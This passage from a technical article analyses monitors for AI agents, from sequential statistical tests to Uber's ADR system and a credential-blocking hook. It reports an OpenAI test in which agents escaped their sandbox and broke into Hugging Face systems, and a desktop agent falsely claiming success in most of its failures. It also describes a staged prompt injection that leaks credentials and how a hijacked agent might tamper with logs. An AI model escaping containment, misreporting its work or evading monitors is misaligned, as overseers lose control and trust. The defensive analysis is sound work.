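The operator can then choose between two thresholds. One is 1/α, from Ville's inequality, which limits false alarms if the estimated ratios are correct. The other is calculated from the highest value M reaches in each session of a separate set of successful sessions. This threshold limits the false-alarm rate with a chosen confidence, and the calculation and minimum sample sizes are the same as for Gao's activation monitors.

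The guarantee for this calibrated threshold holds for any score, however badly estimated, so it does not depend on Ville's inequality. The likelihood ratio only provides a better score to calibrate. Sadhuka and colleagues recommend the calibrated threshold in general and suggest 1/α for agents that may run for very many steps or never stop.

### Six datasets and three agents

The original tests cover online chess games and five sets of questions: GSM8k and MATH (mathematics), HotpotQA (facts that require several searches), MedQA (medical exams) and MMLU-Pro (a broad range of subjects). Two of the three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, call tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 estimates the chance of success after each call. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasons step by step, and a model trained to judge reasoning steps scores its work. A revised version of the paper adds AIME, a mathematics competition.

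The verifiers were weak, with average AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70 on the question sets. For the main results, the researchers calibrated on 20% of the sessions, using half of those to estimate the ratios and half to set the threshold, and tested on the other 80%. They repeated this with 50 random splits.

The E-valuator paper compares its method with three simpler rules. The raw verifier raises an alarm when the estimated chance of success falls below α. The recalibrated verifier does the same after adjusting the scores to match how often sessions really succeed. The third rule uses E-valuator's ratios with a Bonferroni correction for the number of steps.

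Recalibrating a verifier's scores does not guarantee the false-alarm rate, as an example in the paper shows. Suppose a verifier gives 99% of sessions a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance, and both estimates are accurate. Just under 1% of sessions then succeed, and about half of those have the low score. A rule that flags every score below 1% would therefore wrongly flag about 50% of successful sessions.

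On the question sets, both versions of E-valuator kept false alarms within the limit at every budget tested. The table gives the results on HotpotQA with a budget of 50%.

| Method | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrated verifier | 61% | 84% |
| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | 48% | 81% |
| E-valuator, 1/α threshold | 21% | 62% |

The recalibrated verifier detected the most failures but exceeded the false-alarm budget. A 50% budget is far higher than a security team would accept. If 2% of sessions failed, about 3% of the calibrated version's alerts would point to real failures.

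The 1/α threshold was especially conservative in short sessions. On MedQA, where sessions average 2.4 steps, it raised false alarms in only 4.5% of successful sessions at the same 50% budget. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over a session of any length, so most of the budget goes unused when an agent stops after two or three steps.

The revised version compares E-valuator with a more demanding baseline, a calibrated threshold on the verifier's raw scores, which also stayed within the limit. E-valuator detected at least as many failures as this baseline on GSM8k, MMLU-Pro and AIME. It was also usually faster. On HotpotQA, with a 40% budget, it detected failing sessions within 3.2 steps on average, compared with 4.3 for the baseline.

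Early alarms can also save computation. Sadhuka and colleagues stopped Claude Sonnet 4 on MATH whenever E-valuator raised an alarm. The agent used 81% of the original tokens, but accuracy fell from 58% to 50%. The raw and recalibrated verifiers needed more than 95% of the tokens to keep the same accuracy. Many of the alarms on MATH came after the first step, so the early scores contained much of the useful evidence.

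### Long sessions and imperfect estimates

The 1/α threshold raised too many false alarms at strict budgets when Sadhuka and colleagues tested it on chess games. They tested whether White would win, using Stockfish, a chess program, to score the position after each move. Games often last more than 50 moves, and they attribute the extra false alarms to errors in the estimated ratios for long games. Few games reach the later moves, so the regressions for those moves have less training data.

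Outside tests found a similar problem in much shorter sessions. When Schirmer and colleagues ran E-valuator on mathematical solutions by Mistral-7B, the 1/α version exceeded the strict false-alarm budgets of 5% and 10%. The extra false alarms make its detection rate, the highest at those budgets, less impressive. The version with a calibrated threshold stayed within its budgets. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, it detected more harmful cases than the other methods.

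E-valuator raised alarms late in Schirmer and colleagues' tests, but usually raised them quickly in Sadhuka and colleagues' own. The two sets of tests used different data and verifiers, and the way of measuring delay may also matter. Schirmer and colleagues averaged delay only over the failures that each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches difficult cases near the end gets a longer average delay.

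An operator who wanted to detect harm instead of failure would need labelled harmful sessions to train the regressions. In theory, a poor model of harmful sessions could make the monitor miss more harm but wouldn't add false alarms, because the average multiplier in a harmless session stays at 1 for any distribution in the numerator, as long as the denominator correctly describes harmless sessions. But E-valuator estimates the whole ratio at once, so errors in the data on harmful sessions can affect both parts. The calibrated threshold is therefore safer for rare harms, since it needs only harmless sessions to limit false alarms.

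### CUSUM and harm that starts late

When the accumulated evidence of an attack falls during a long harmless stretch, a later attack becomes harder to detect. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this by adding up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios and resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies CUSUM to radio signals, explains that without the reset, detection would be delayed while the total climbed back to zero after a change.

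In the running example, a flag adds 1.61. With a threshold of log 20 = 3.00, two flags raise an alarm if at most two unflagged events come between them. This holds at any point in the session, even after 1,000 harmless events.

This sensitivity makes CUSUM exceed the false-alarm limit. About two-thirds of harmless sessions with 1,000 events would contain such a pair of flags by chance. CUSUM's standard guarantee covers the average time until a false alarm, which is at least 20 events for this threshold. According to *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026), Page introduced CUSUM in 1954, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that it minimises a standard measure of worst-case delay. That makes it attractive for a continuously running machine that someone can inspect after each alarm.

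Even when the average time between false alarms sounds long, many agent sessions can still have one. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which covers detecting the point where a model starts making things up, equates an average of 100 steps between false alarms with a false-alarm rate of 1% per step. At that rate, about 40% of harmless 50-step sessions would raise an alarm if steps were independent.

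An operator can still use CUSUM within sessions by setting its threshold from the highest total reached in each of many harmless sessions. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for an agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent attempted 361 OSWorld benchmark tasks and failed 71, claiming success in 64 of those failures. At each step, the monitor combines six signals, such as unusual screen changes, output length and phrases like "not working", and adds the amount by which they exceed normal levels to a running total.

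With a 10% false-alarm limit at 95% confidence, the monitor flagged 6.6% of successful sessions and 42.3% of failed ones. Half of the correct alarms came at least 31 steps before the end of the session. About 61% of alarms in this test were correct, but that share would fall to about 12% if only 2% of sessions failed.

On separate test sessions, the monitor detected 41% of failures, modestly more than the 34% detected by a simple limit on the number of steps. It did best when the agent struggled for a long time. It caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications but none on media-player or document tasks, where the agent usually made a quick mistake and confidently reported success. It would probably also miss an attacker who needs only one or two steps.

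Kumar and colleagues also tried an e-process on the same agent. It stayed within the false-alarm budget, with false alarms in 9.7% of successful sessions. It raised alarms earlier but flagged fewer failures. When they gave the agent a stronger planning model and kept the old threshold, the CUSUM monitor's false-alarm rate tripled.

### Watching a rate across thousands of sessions

Repeated checks also add false alarms when an operator tracks how often the monitor flags sessions. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1% of sessions. A higher rate could mean that an attack is under way or that the threshold no longer fits the agents' work, so the operator tests after every session whether the rate has risen.

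The developers of the *agentnorm* library simulated 20,000 streams of 10,000 sessions in which the rate never changed. They compared several tests designed for a 5% chance of a false alarm:

| Test | Streams with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Ordinary test, once after 10,000 sessions | 4.3% |
| Ordinary test after every session | 34.9% |
| Ordinary test after every session, starting after 100 | 29.8% |
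| Sequential test after every session | 3.1% |

A company with 10,000 sessions a day would complete one such stream daily. Waiting for the first 100 sessions helps little because most of the checks come later.

The sequential test is an e-process for the flag rate. A likelihood ratio requires a specific alternative, such as a rate of 2%, but the operator doesn't know how far the rate might rise, so the test averages the ratios for many higher rates. An average of e-processes is also an e-process, so Ville's inequality still applies.

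The main cost is delay. When the developers doubled the rate from 1% to 2%, the median number of sessions before an alarm depended on when the change happened:

| Sessions before the change | Delay, sequential test | Delay, ordinary test after every session |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 879 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1,460 | 781 |
| 5,000 | 2,724 | 1,553 |

The delay grows because a long normal history counts as evidence against a change, just as unflagged events do within a session. The company runs 2,724 sessions in about six and a half hours. An agent that runs ten times a day would need 88 days to run even 879 sessions.

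The 5% limit also depends on the true baseline being at most 1%. If the operator estimated the baseline from too few sessions and the true rate is 1.2%, the test may raise an alarm when nothing has changed. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) handles this uncertainty by testing against a high-confidence upper limit on the rate. It divides the total allowed false-alarm probability between the chance that this upper limit is too low and the chance of a false alarm when it is correct.

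This division matters for companies that often change their agents. If an operator sets a new upper limit after each of 100 updates, and each limit has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 99.4%. Splitting the 5% equally among the updates, as with limits for several roles, lowers that chance to 4.9% but requires looser limits or more calibration data.

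### Harmless changes that raise alarms

Dubey and Huo's monitor watches a service that answers questions with a set of possible answers. A miss occurs when the set omits the correct one. The monitor tests whether misses exceed an allowed rate b by updating its evidence after each question:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + λ(miss − b))

Here "miss" is 1 or 0, and λ is the size of a bet that the miss rate is too high. With b = 10% and λ = 2, a miss multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and a correct set multiplies it by 0.8. At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 1. The monitor sets each bet using only earlier results.

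A *conformal test martingale* instead tests whether the scores have changed at all. It ranks each new score against the earlier ones, breaking ties at random, and converts the rank into a conformal p-value. If the scores are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale accumulates evidence against this pattern, for example by multiplying the evidence so far by 0.5/√p at each new score. A p-value of 1% multiplies it by 5, and one of 81% by about 0.56. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces the method to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003.

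To compare the methods, Dubey and Huo changed the simulated scores in three ways without moving any across the threshold, so every miss stayed the same. The martingale raised alarms on 14.2%, 96.4% and 96.9% of streams, while the monitor that counted misses raised them on 0.3% in each case. The martingale worked as designed, because the scores had changed, but an operator who treated its alarms as evidence of harm would have been wrong every time.

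Such an alarm is still useful as a warning that a conformal threshold may need recalibrating, since that threshold also depends on exchangeability. It would be better sent to whoever maintains the monitor than to the people who review suspicious sessions.

The comparison also included CUSUM and a similar method called Shiryaev–Roberts, with thresholds calibrated for a 5% chance of a false alarm within 5,000 questions. With the same thresholds over 20,000 questions, these methods raised false alarms on between 19.3% and 27.4% of unchanged streams. The betting monitor, whose threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions, raised false alarms on 3.6%.

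CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts were better at detecting a small change. When the miss rate rose from 10% to 12.3%, they detected between 91.7% and 93.6% of the changes within the 5,000-question streams, compared with 60.3% for the betting monitor and 34.3% for the martingale. However, the researchers had configured CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts with the new miss rate, which an operator would not know in advance. When the miss rate rose to 14.6% or more, all four methods detected at least 97% of the changes.

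The betting monitor requires a label showing whether each answer set contained the correct answer, while the martingale requires only scores. In agent security, a person would usually have to investigate a session to supply the equivalent label. An operator can label only a sample chosen in advance and place no bet on the rest, but if reviewers label one session in 50, collecting the same evidence takes 50 times as many sessions.

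## ADR at Uber: session alerts reviewed by a security team

Uber monitors coding agents such as Cursor and Claude Code with a system called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR). Security analysts investigate each session it flags and label the alert true or false. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system had run for more than ten months, covering over 7,200 employee laptops and more than 10,000 sessions a day. About half of its alerts were false.

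By 2026, traffic had grown to more than 200,000 sessions a day, according to conference slides on the system by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026). If the session false-alarm rate stayed the same, twenty times as many sessions would produce twenty times as many false alerts.

### Rebuilding sessions from local logs

Ordinary security software on a laptop records which files a program writes and which servers it contacts, but not why. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads the keys that give access to other machines and then contacts an outside server. Either action could be normal in another session, but they are suspicious here because the user asked for a summary.

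ADR therefore collects the user's request along with the agent's actions. Coding agents keep logs on the laptop, and a small program called the sensor reads them once an hour. It links related entries to rebuild each session, from the user's prompt through the agent's reasoning and tool calls to the results. It also records which outside tools the agent could use. Each sensor run takes about 0.18 seconds.

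An alternative to reading local logs is a gateway, a server between the agents and their tools that inspects calls as they happen. Li and colleagues decided against it because it requires changes to the agents, does not work with streamed responses and misses much of the context. But with local logs, the evidence can be up to an hour old, and a hijacked agent that can run commands on the laptop might alter the logs before the sensor reads them.

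In a staged attack, a malicious email created a ticket with hidden instructions, and an agent that read the ticket sent credentials to an outside server. ADR flagged the injection, the access to the credentials and the transfer, and connected them. The logs therefore contain enough information to trace such an attack, though one staged case can't show how often ADR would catch real ones.

### A cheap screen and a slower investigation

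A language model first screens everything the sensor collects. It looks for phrases typical of injections, requests that involve credentials, changes to permissions and risky combinations of ordinary steps. It is instructed to forward anything doubtful and drop only what is clearly harmless.

A second model investigates what the first passes on. It can read the source code of the tools the agent used, look up descriptions of known attacks and check the company's security policies. Some of these descriptions come from an automated search, in which AI agents vary known attacks, try them in an isolated environment and keep the ones that get furthest, look most innocent and could do the most damage.

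Li and colleagues tested the design on ADR-Bench, their own benchmark of 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, using GPT-4o for the screen and Claude Sonnet 4 for the investigation. They also tested it with one component removed at a time. Where the paper gives only detection and F1, the number of false alarms can be calculated from those two figures.

| Version of ADR | Attacks caught | False alarms in 260 harmless tasks |
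|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 0 |
| No source code of tools | 57.1% | 5 |
| No descriptions of known attacks | 58.5% | 2 |
| No company policies | 67.5% | 0 |
| No first screen | 80.5% | 2 |

Access to source code helped most, both in catching attacks and in clearing harmless tasks, presumably because a tool's name and description do not always show what it does. Company policies made no real difference, and Li and colleagues suspect this is because most attacks in the benchmark break obvious rules. The versions' results differ by only a few tasks, so the ranking of the components is uncertain.

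### False alarms that pass both stages

A harmless session reaches an analyst only if both stages get it wrong. Let f₁ be the share of harmless sessions that the first stage passes on, and g the share of those that the second stage wrongly confirms. Then

session false-alarm rate = f₁ × g

If the two stages make unrelated errors, g equals f₂, the share of all harmless sessions that the second stage would flag on its own. With f₁ = 10% and f₂ = 1%, the combined rate is 0.1%, or 10 false alerts per 10,000 harmless sessions.

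In practice, a session that confuses one model is likely to confuse another. Suppose that 5% of harmless sessions are unusually complex and that both stages err far more often on those:

| Harmless sessions | Share of total | First stage flags | Second stage would flag | Flagged by both, as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | 5% | 80% | 16% | 0.64% |
| Others | 95% | 6.3% | 0.21% | 0.01% |
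| All | 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.65% |

Each stage has the same overall error rate as before, but 65 false alerts per 10,000 sessions now get through instead of 10, and nearly all of them come from complex sessions. The combined rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two stages' rates, which is 1% here. At that limit, the first stage would save computation but would not prevent any false alarms.

Overlap between the stages' misses increases the share of harmful sessions they catch together. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful sessions and the second catches 80%, together they catch 72% when their misses are unrelated. They catch 80% if the first stage misses only sessions that the second would also miss.

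The first stage of ADR is a very lenient filter. On the benchmark, it settled 40.7% of the tasks and sent the other 179 to the second stage. At most 42 of those were attacks, so it sent on at least 137 of the 260 harmless tasks, or 53%. Avoiding false alarms therefore depended mostly on the second stage.

The second stage alone wrongly flagged two harmless tasks, and adding the screen removed both false alarms. That would happen about one time in five if the two stages' errors were unrelated, so the result is only weak evidence of how much the errors overlap.

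The screen also missed about one in six of the attacks that the second stage would have caught. It cut the average cost per task from $0.031 to $0.024 and the average time from 28.1 to 18.5 seconds. A company with 10,000 sessions a day would save $70 a day, which is a poorer reason to miss attacks than reducing false alarms would be. Two false alarms in 260 tasks corresponds to about 77 per 10,000 sessions, and a team that has to investigate each one may well prefer the lower detection rate.

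A first stage saves much more computation when it sends only a small share of cases to the second stage. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's classifiers for policy violations in model outputs, which originally added 23% to computing costs. Running a light check on everything and the heavier analysis only on the small share it flags cut this to about 1%.

### What the analysts found

Uber's analysts sorted the alerts into three groups. They labelled 34% as true, 17% as true but not malicious, and 49% as false.

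The true alerts most often involved exposed credentials, such as a password or access token that an employee had accidentally shared outside the company's network. An alert counted as true if it identified a real security problem, whether or not it was an attack.

The middle group came mainly from Uber's own security testers, who attack the company's systems to find weaknesses. ADR recognised their behaviour correctly but could not determine that they had permission. Its precision was 34% if the middle group counts as false alarms and 51% if it counts as true alerts. An operator could give testers their own role with a more lenient threshold. Without the testers' alerts, 41% of the rest would be true. But an attacker who took over a tester's laptop would benefit from the same leniency, so keeping the alerts and marking them as probable tests would be safer.

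Most of the false alerts came from sessions with a lot of context, such as those in which an agent analysed a large codebase. A long record contains more text that resembles an attack, such as code that handles passwords, and the intent behind it is harder to follow. ADR avoids the any-flag rule by making one decision about each session, but evidently a long session can still make a false alert more likely.

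Li and colleagues argue that many of these false alerts were cautious escalations of difficult sessions rather than false positives in the benchmark sense. That fairly describes how the system is meant to work, but an analyst still has to read the session. With 49% of its alerts false, ADR is probably already past the point where, according to the studies Axelsson cited, most people stop trusting a device.

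The average also doesn't show how precision differs between kinds of alert. According to Li and colleagues, leaks of credentials and other data are relatively common at Uber, while other kinds of attack are extremely rare. Suppose that 60 of every 100 alerts concern credentials and 30 of those are true, while 4 of the other 40 are true. Overall precision would be 34%, as at Uber, but only 10% of alerts about other attacks, such as a hijacked agent, would be true.

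### How many alerts, and how many missed attacks

The analysts' percentages don't show how many alerts there were. With 10,000 sessions a day and 49% of alerts false, the session false-alarm rate would be 0.1% if there were 20 alerts a day and about 5% if there were 1,000. One team member could handle 20 alerts a day, but 1,000 would take more than 80 hours of work a day at Erbacher's pace of 12 alerts an hour.

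The paper has only indirect evidence on the number of alerts. ADR found hundreds of serious credential exposures, but a single credential can appear in many sessions, so the number of exposures is not the number of alerts. Li and colleagues also report that credential alerts soon became too numerous for people to review.

Salesforce, which sells business software, has published its monitor's alert volume but not its precision. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a conference talk by Rittinghouse and Huang (2026), describes how the monitor reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts. The monitor compares how an agent accesses data with what is normal for that user, agent and customer. It never reads the prompts, which belong to Salesforce's customers.

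ADR processed roughly 60,000 prompts for every alert, which published notes on the talk, also titled *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, mislabel as a signal-to-noise ratio. A program that flagged 30 random sessions a day would have the same ratio. According to the notes, the team adjusts its detection rules to produce the number of alerts it wants, so the low volume partly reflects a choice about workload. Any monitor can reach such a target with a strict enough threshold, but it will miss more attacks, and the notes give no figure for missed attacks. The team was still working on scoring past alerts as correct or incorrect.

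The pilot monitor scored sessions in batches, 12 to 24 hours later. New agents produced extra noise for about their first 14 days. The speakers advised security teams to plan for this, because analysts who see many false alerts on the first day may lose trust in the monitor.

Because of false alarms, OpenAI also limits when its monitors can page staff. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an account of the company's October post on its internal monitoring, reports that only alerts from the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can page someone at night. Other alerts page staff during working hours. OpenAI has turned off paging for internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

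Uber's labels also leave out the sessions that ADR did not flag, so they can't show how many attacks it missed. One remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged sessions. OpenAI does a version of this, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026), by sending a random 5% of the activity that passes the first screen to the next stage anyway. Each problem in the sample represents about 20 in all the unflagged traffic, provided the next stage recognises it.

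When attacks are rare, analysts have to read many sessions for such samples to be useful. If Uber's analysts read about 3,000 random unflagged sessions and found no attacks, they could be 95% confident only that attacks made up less than 0.1% of those sessions. With 10,000 sessions a day, that could still mean up to 10 missed attacks a day.

### No false alarms in 260 tasks

ADR's benchmark results look much better than the analysts' labels. It caught 28 of the 42 attacks and raised no false alarms, for a precision of 100%. Li and colleagues ran three other monitors on the same tasks and on 93 tasks from AgentDojo:

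| Monitor | ADR-Bench attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo false alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

LlamaFirewall flagged 19% of the attacks in ADR-Bench and 15% of the harmless tasks, so its alerts there were very weak evidence of an attack. ADR outperformed the other monitors by a wide margin, but the comparison favored it. The same team built ADR and the benchmark, and the benchmark's attacks and the descriptions that ADR consults follow the same list of 17 attack techniques. The other monitors mostly ran with default or recommended settings.

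Zero false alarms in 260 tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. By the exact bound used for separate roles, the highest false-alarm rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/260) = 1.15%

If the benchmark's harmless tasks matched Uber's harmless sessions, ADR could therefore still produce up to about 115 false alerts per 10,000 sessions. With false alerts making up 49% of the total, analysts would receive about 235 alerts a day at 10,000 sessions a day, and reviewing them would take nearly 20 hours at Erbacher's pace. At 200,000 sessions a day, the same rate would produce about 2,300 false alerts a day.

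The real rate could be even higher, because the benchmark probably does not match production. Its tasks are not short, averaging 28.5 tool calls, but GPT-4 generated some of the harmless ones as variants of existing tasks. The harmless tasks may well include few sessions like the large code analyses that caused most of Uber's false alerts.

The AgentDojo results show how much ADR's false alarm rate depends on the choice of harmless tasks. With the same prompts, ADR wrongly flagged 3 of AgentDojo's 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5%. If the harmless tasks in both benchmarks were equally difficult, there would be only about a 1 in 200 chance of all three false alarms falling in AgentDojo, the smaller set.

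The detection rate is also uncertain. ADR caught 28 of 42 attacks, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 80%. It caught all five attacks that tried to bypass security controls, but only one of the five in which an agent abused permissions it already had. In those attacks, the agent does things it is allowed to do, so less of the session record looks wrong.

### Blocking credentials before they leave

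Even correct session alerts often came too late to stop an exposed credential from leaving the company. The sensor runs once an hour, so an event waits half an hour on average before the first stage can screen it, and the alert then waits in a queue. Once a credential had left, Uber could only ask the team that owned it to replace it.

Uber therefore added a check that acts on single events. In late 2025, Cursor and Claude Code introduced *hooks*, which let a company run its own program at fixed points in an agent's work and block what happens next. Uber's hook scans each prompt before it goes to the agent. It looks for strings that match known credential formats and for strings with high entropy, a measure of randomness. Machine-generated passwords and tokens have much higher entropy than ordinary words. A string that repeats one letter has an entropy of zero bits per character, while a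 long random string of hexadecimal digits has nearly four.

The hook flagged 212 different strings in hundreds of thousands of sessions, and 206 of them were real credentials, a precision of 97.2%. If there were 200,000 sessions, it found about one real credential per 1,000 sessions, the same 0.1% base rate as in the example of the company with 10,000 sessions a day. Its precision is high despite the low base rate because it made only about one mistake per 33,000 sessions. At that rate, a session produces almost no false alarms even though the hook checks every prompt.

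Few monitors could meet such a standard, but this one has an easy task. A credential has a recognisable form, so the hook can detect it without information about the user's intent or earlier events in the session. Reviewers can check a block by looking at the string itself. A mistaken block also does little harm, since the user can change the prompt and continue, whereas a missed credential may already have reached someone else.

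The 97.2% figure counts distinct strings rather than blocks, so a harmless string that employees paste every day, such as a sample key from a manual, would count as one error but interrupt them each time. The figure also does not measure how many credentials got through because they matched no pattern. The hook scans prompts, so it would probably miss a credential that an agent later finds in a file and sends out through a tool.

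Li and colleagues found that simple checks of this kind miss attacks that can be recognised only from what a tool does or how events are connected. No fixed pattern can distinguish an agent that reads a configuration file to fix a bug from one that reads it on an attacker's behalf.

The hook may also make ADR's session alerts look worse. If it had prevented 25 of the 34 true alerts in every 100, analysts would have seen 75 alerts, 9 of them true. Precision would have fallen from 34% to 12%, even though the company was safer and the monitor had not changed.

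A delayed review can still prevent harm that takes longer than the review to unfold. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on that test. Diario TI reports that when OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its current monitors, it found they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in.
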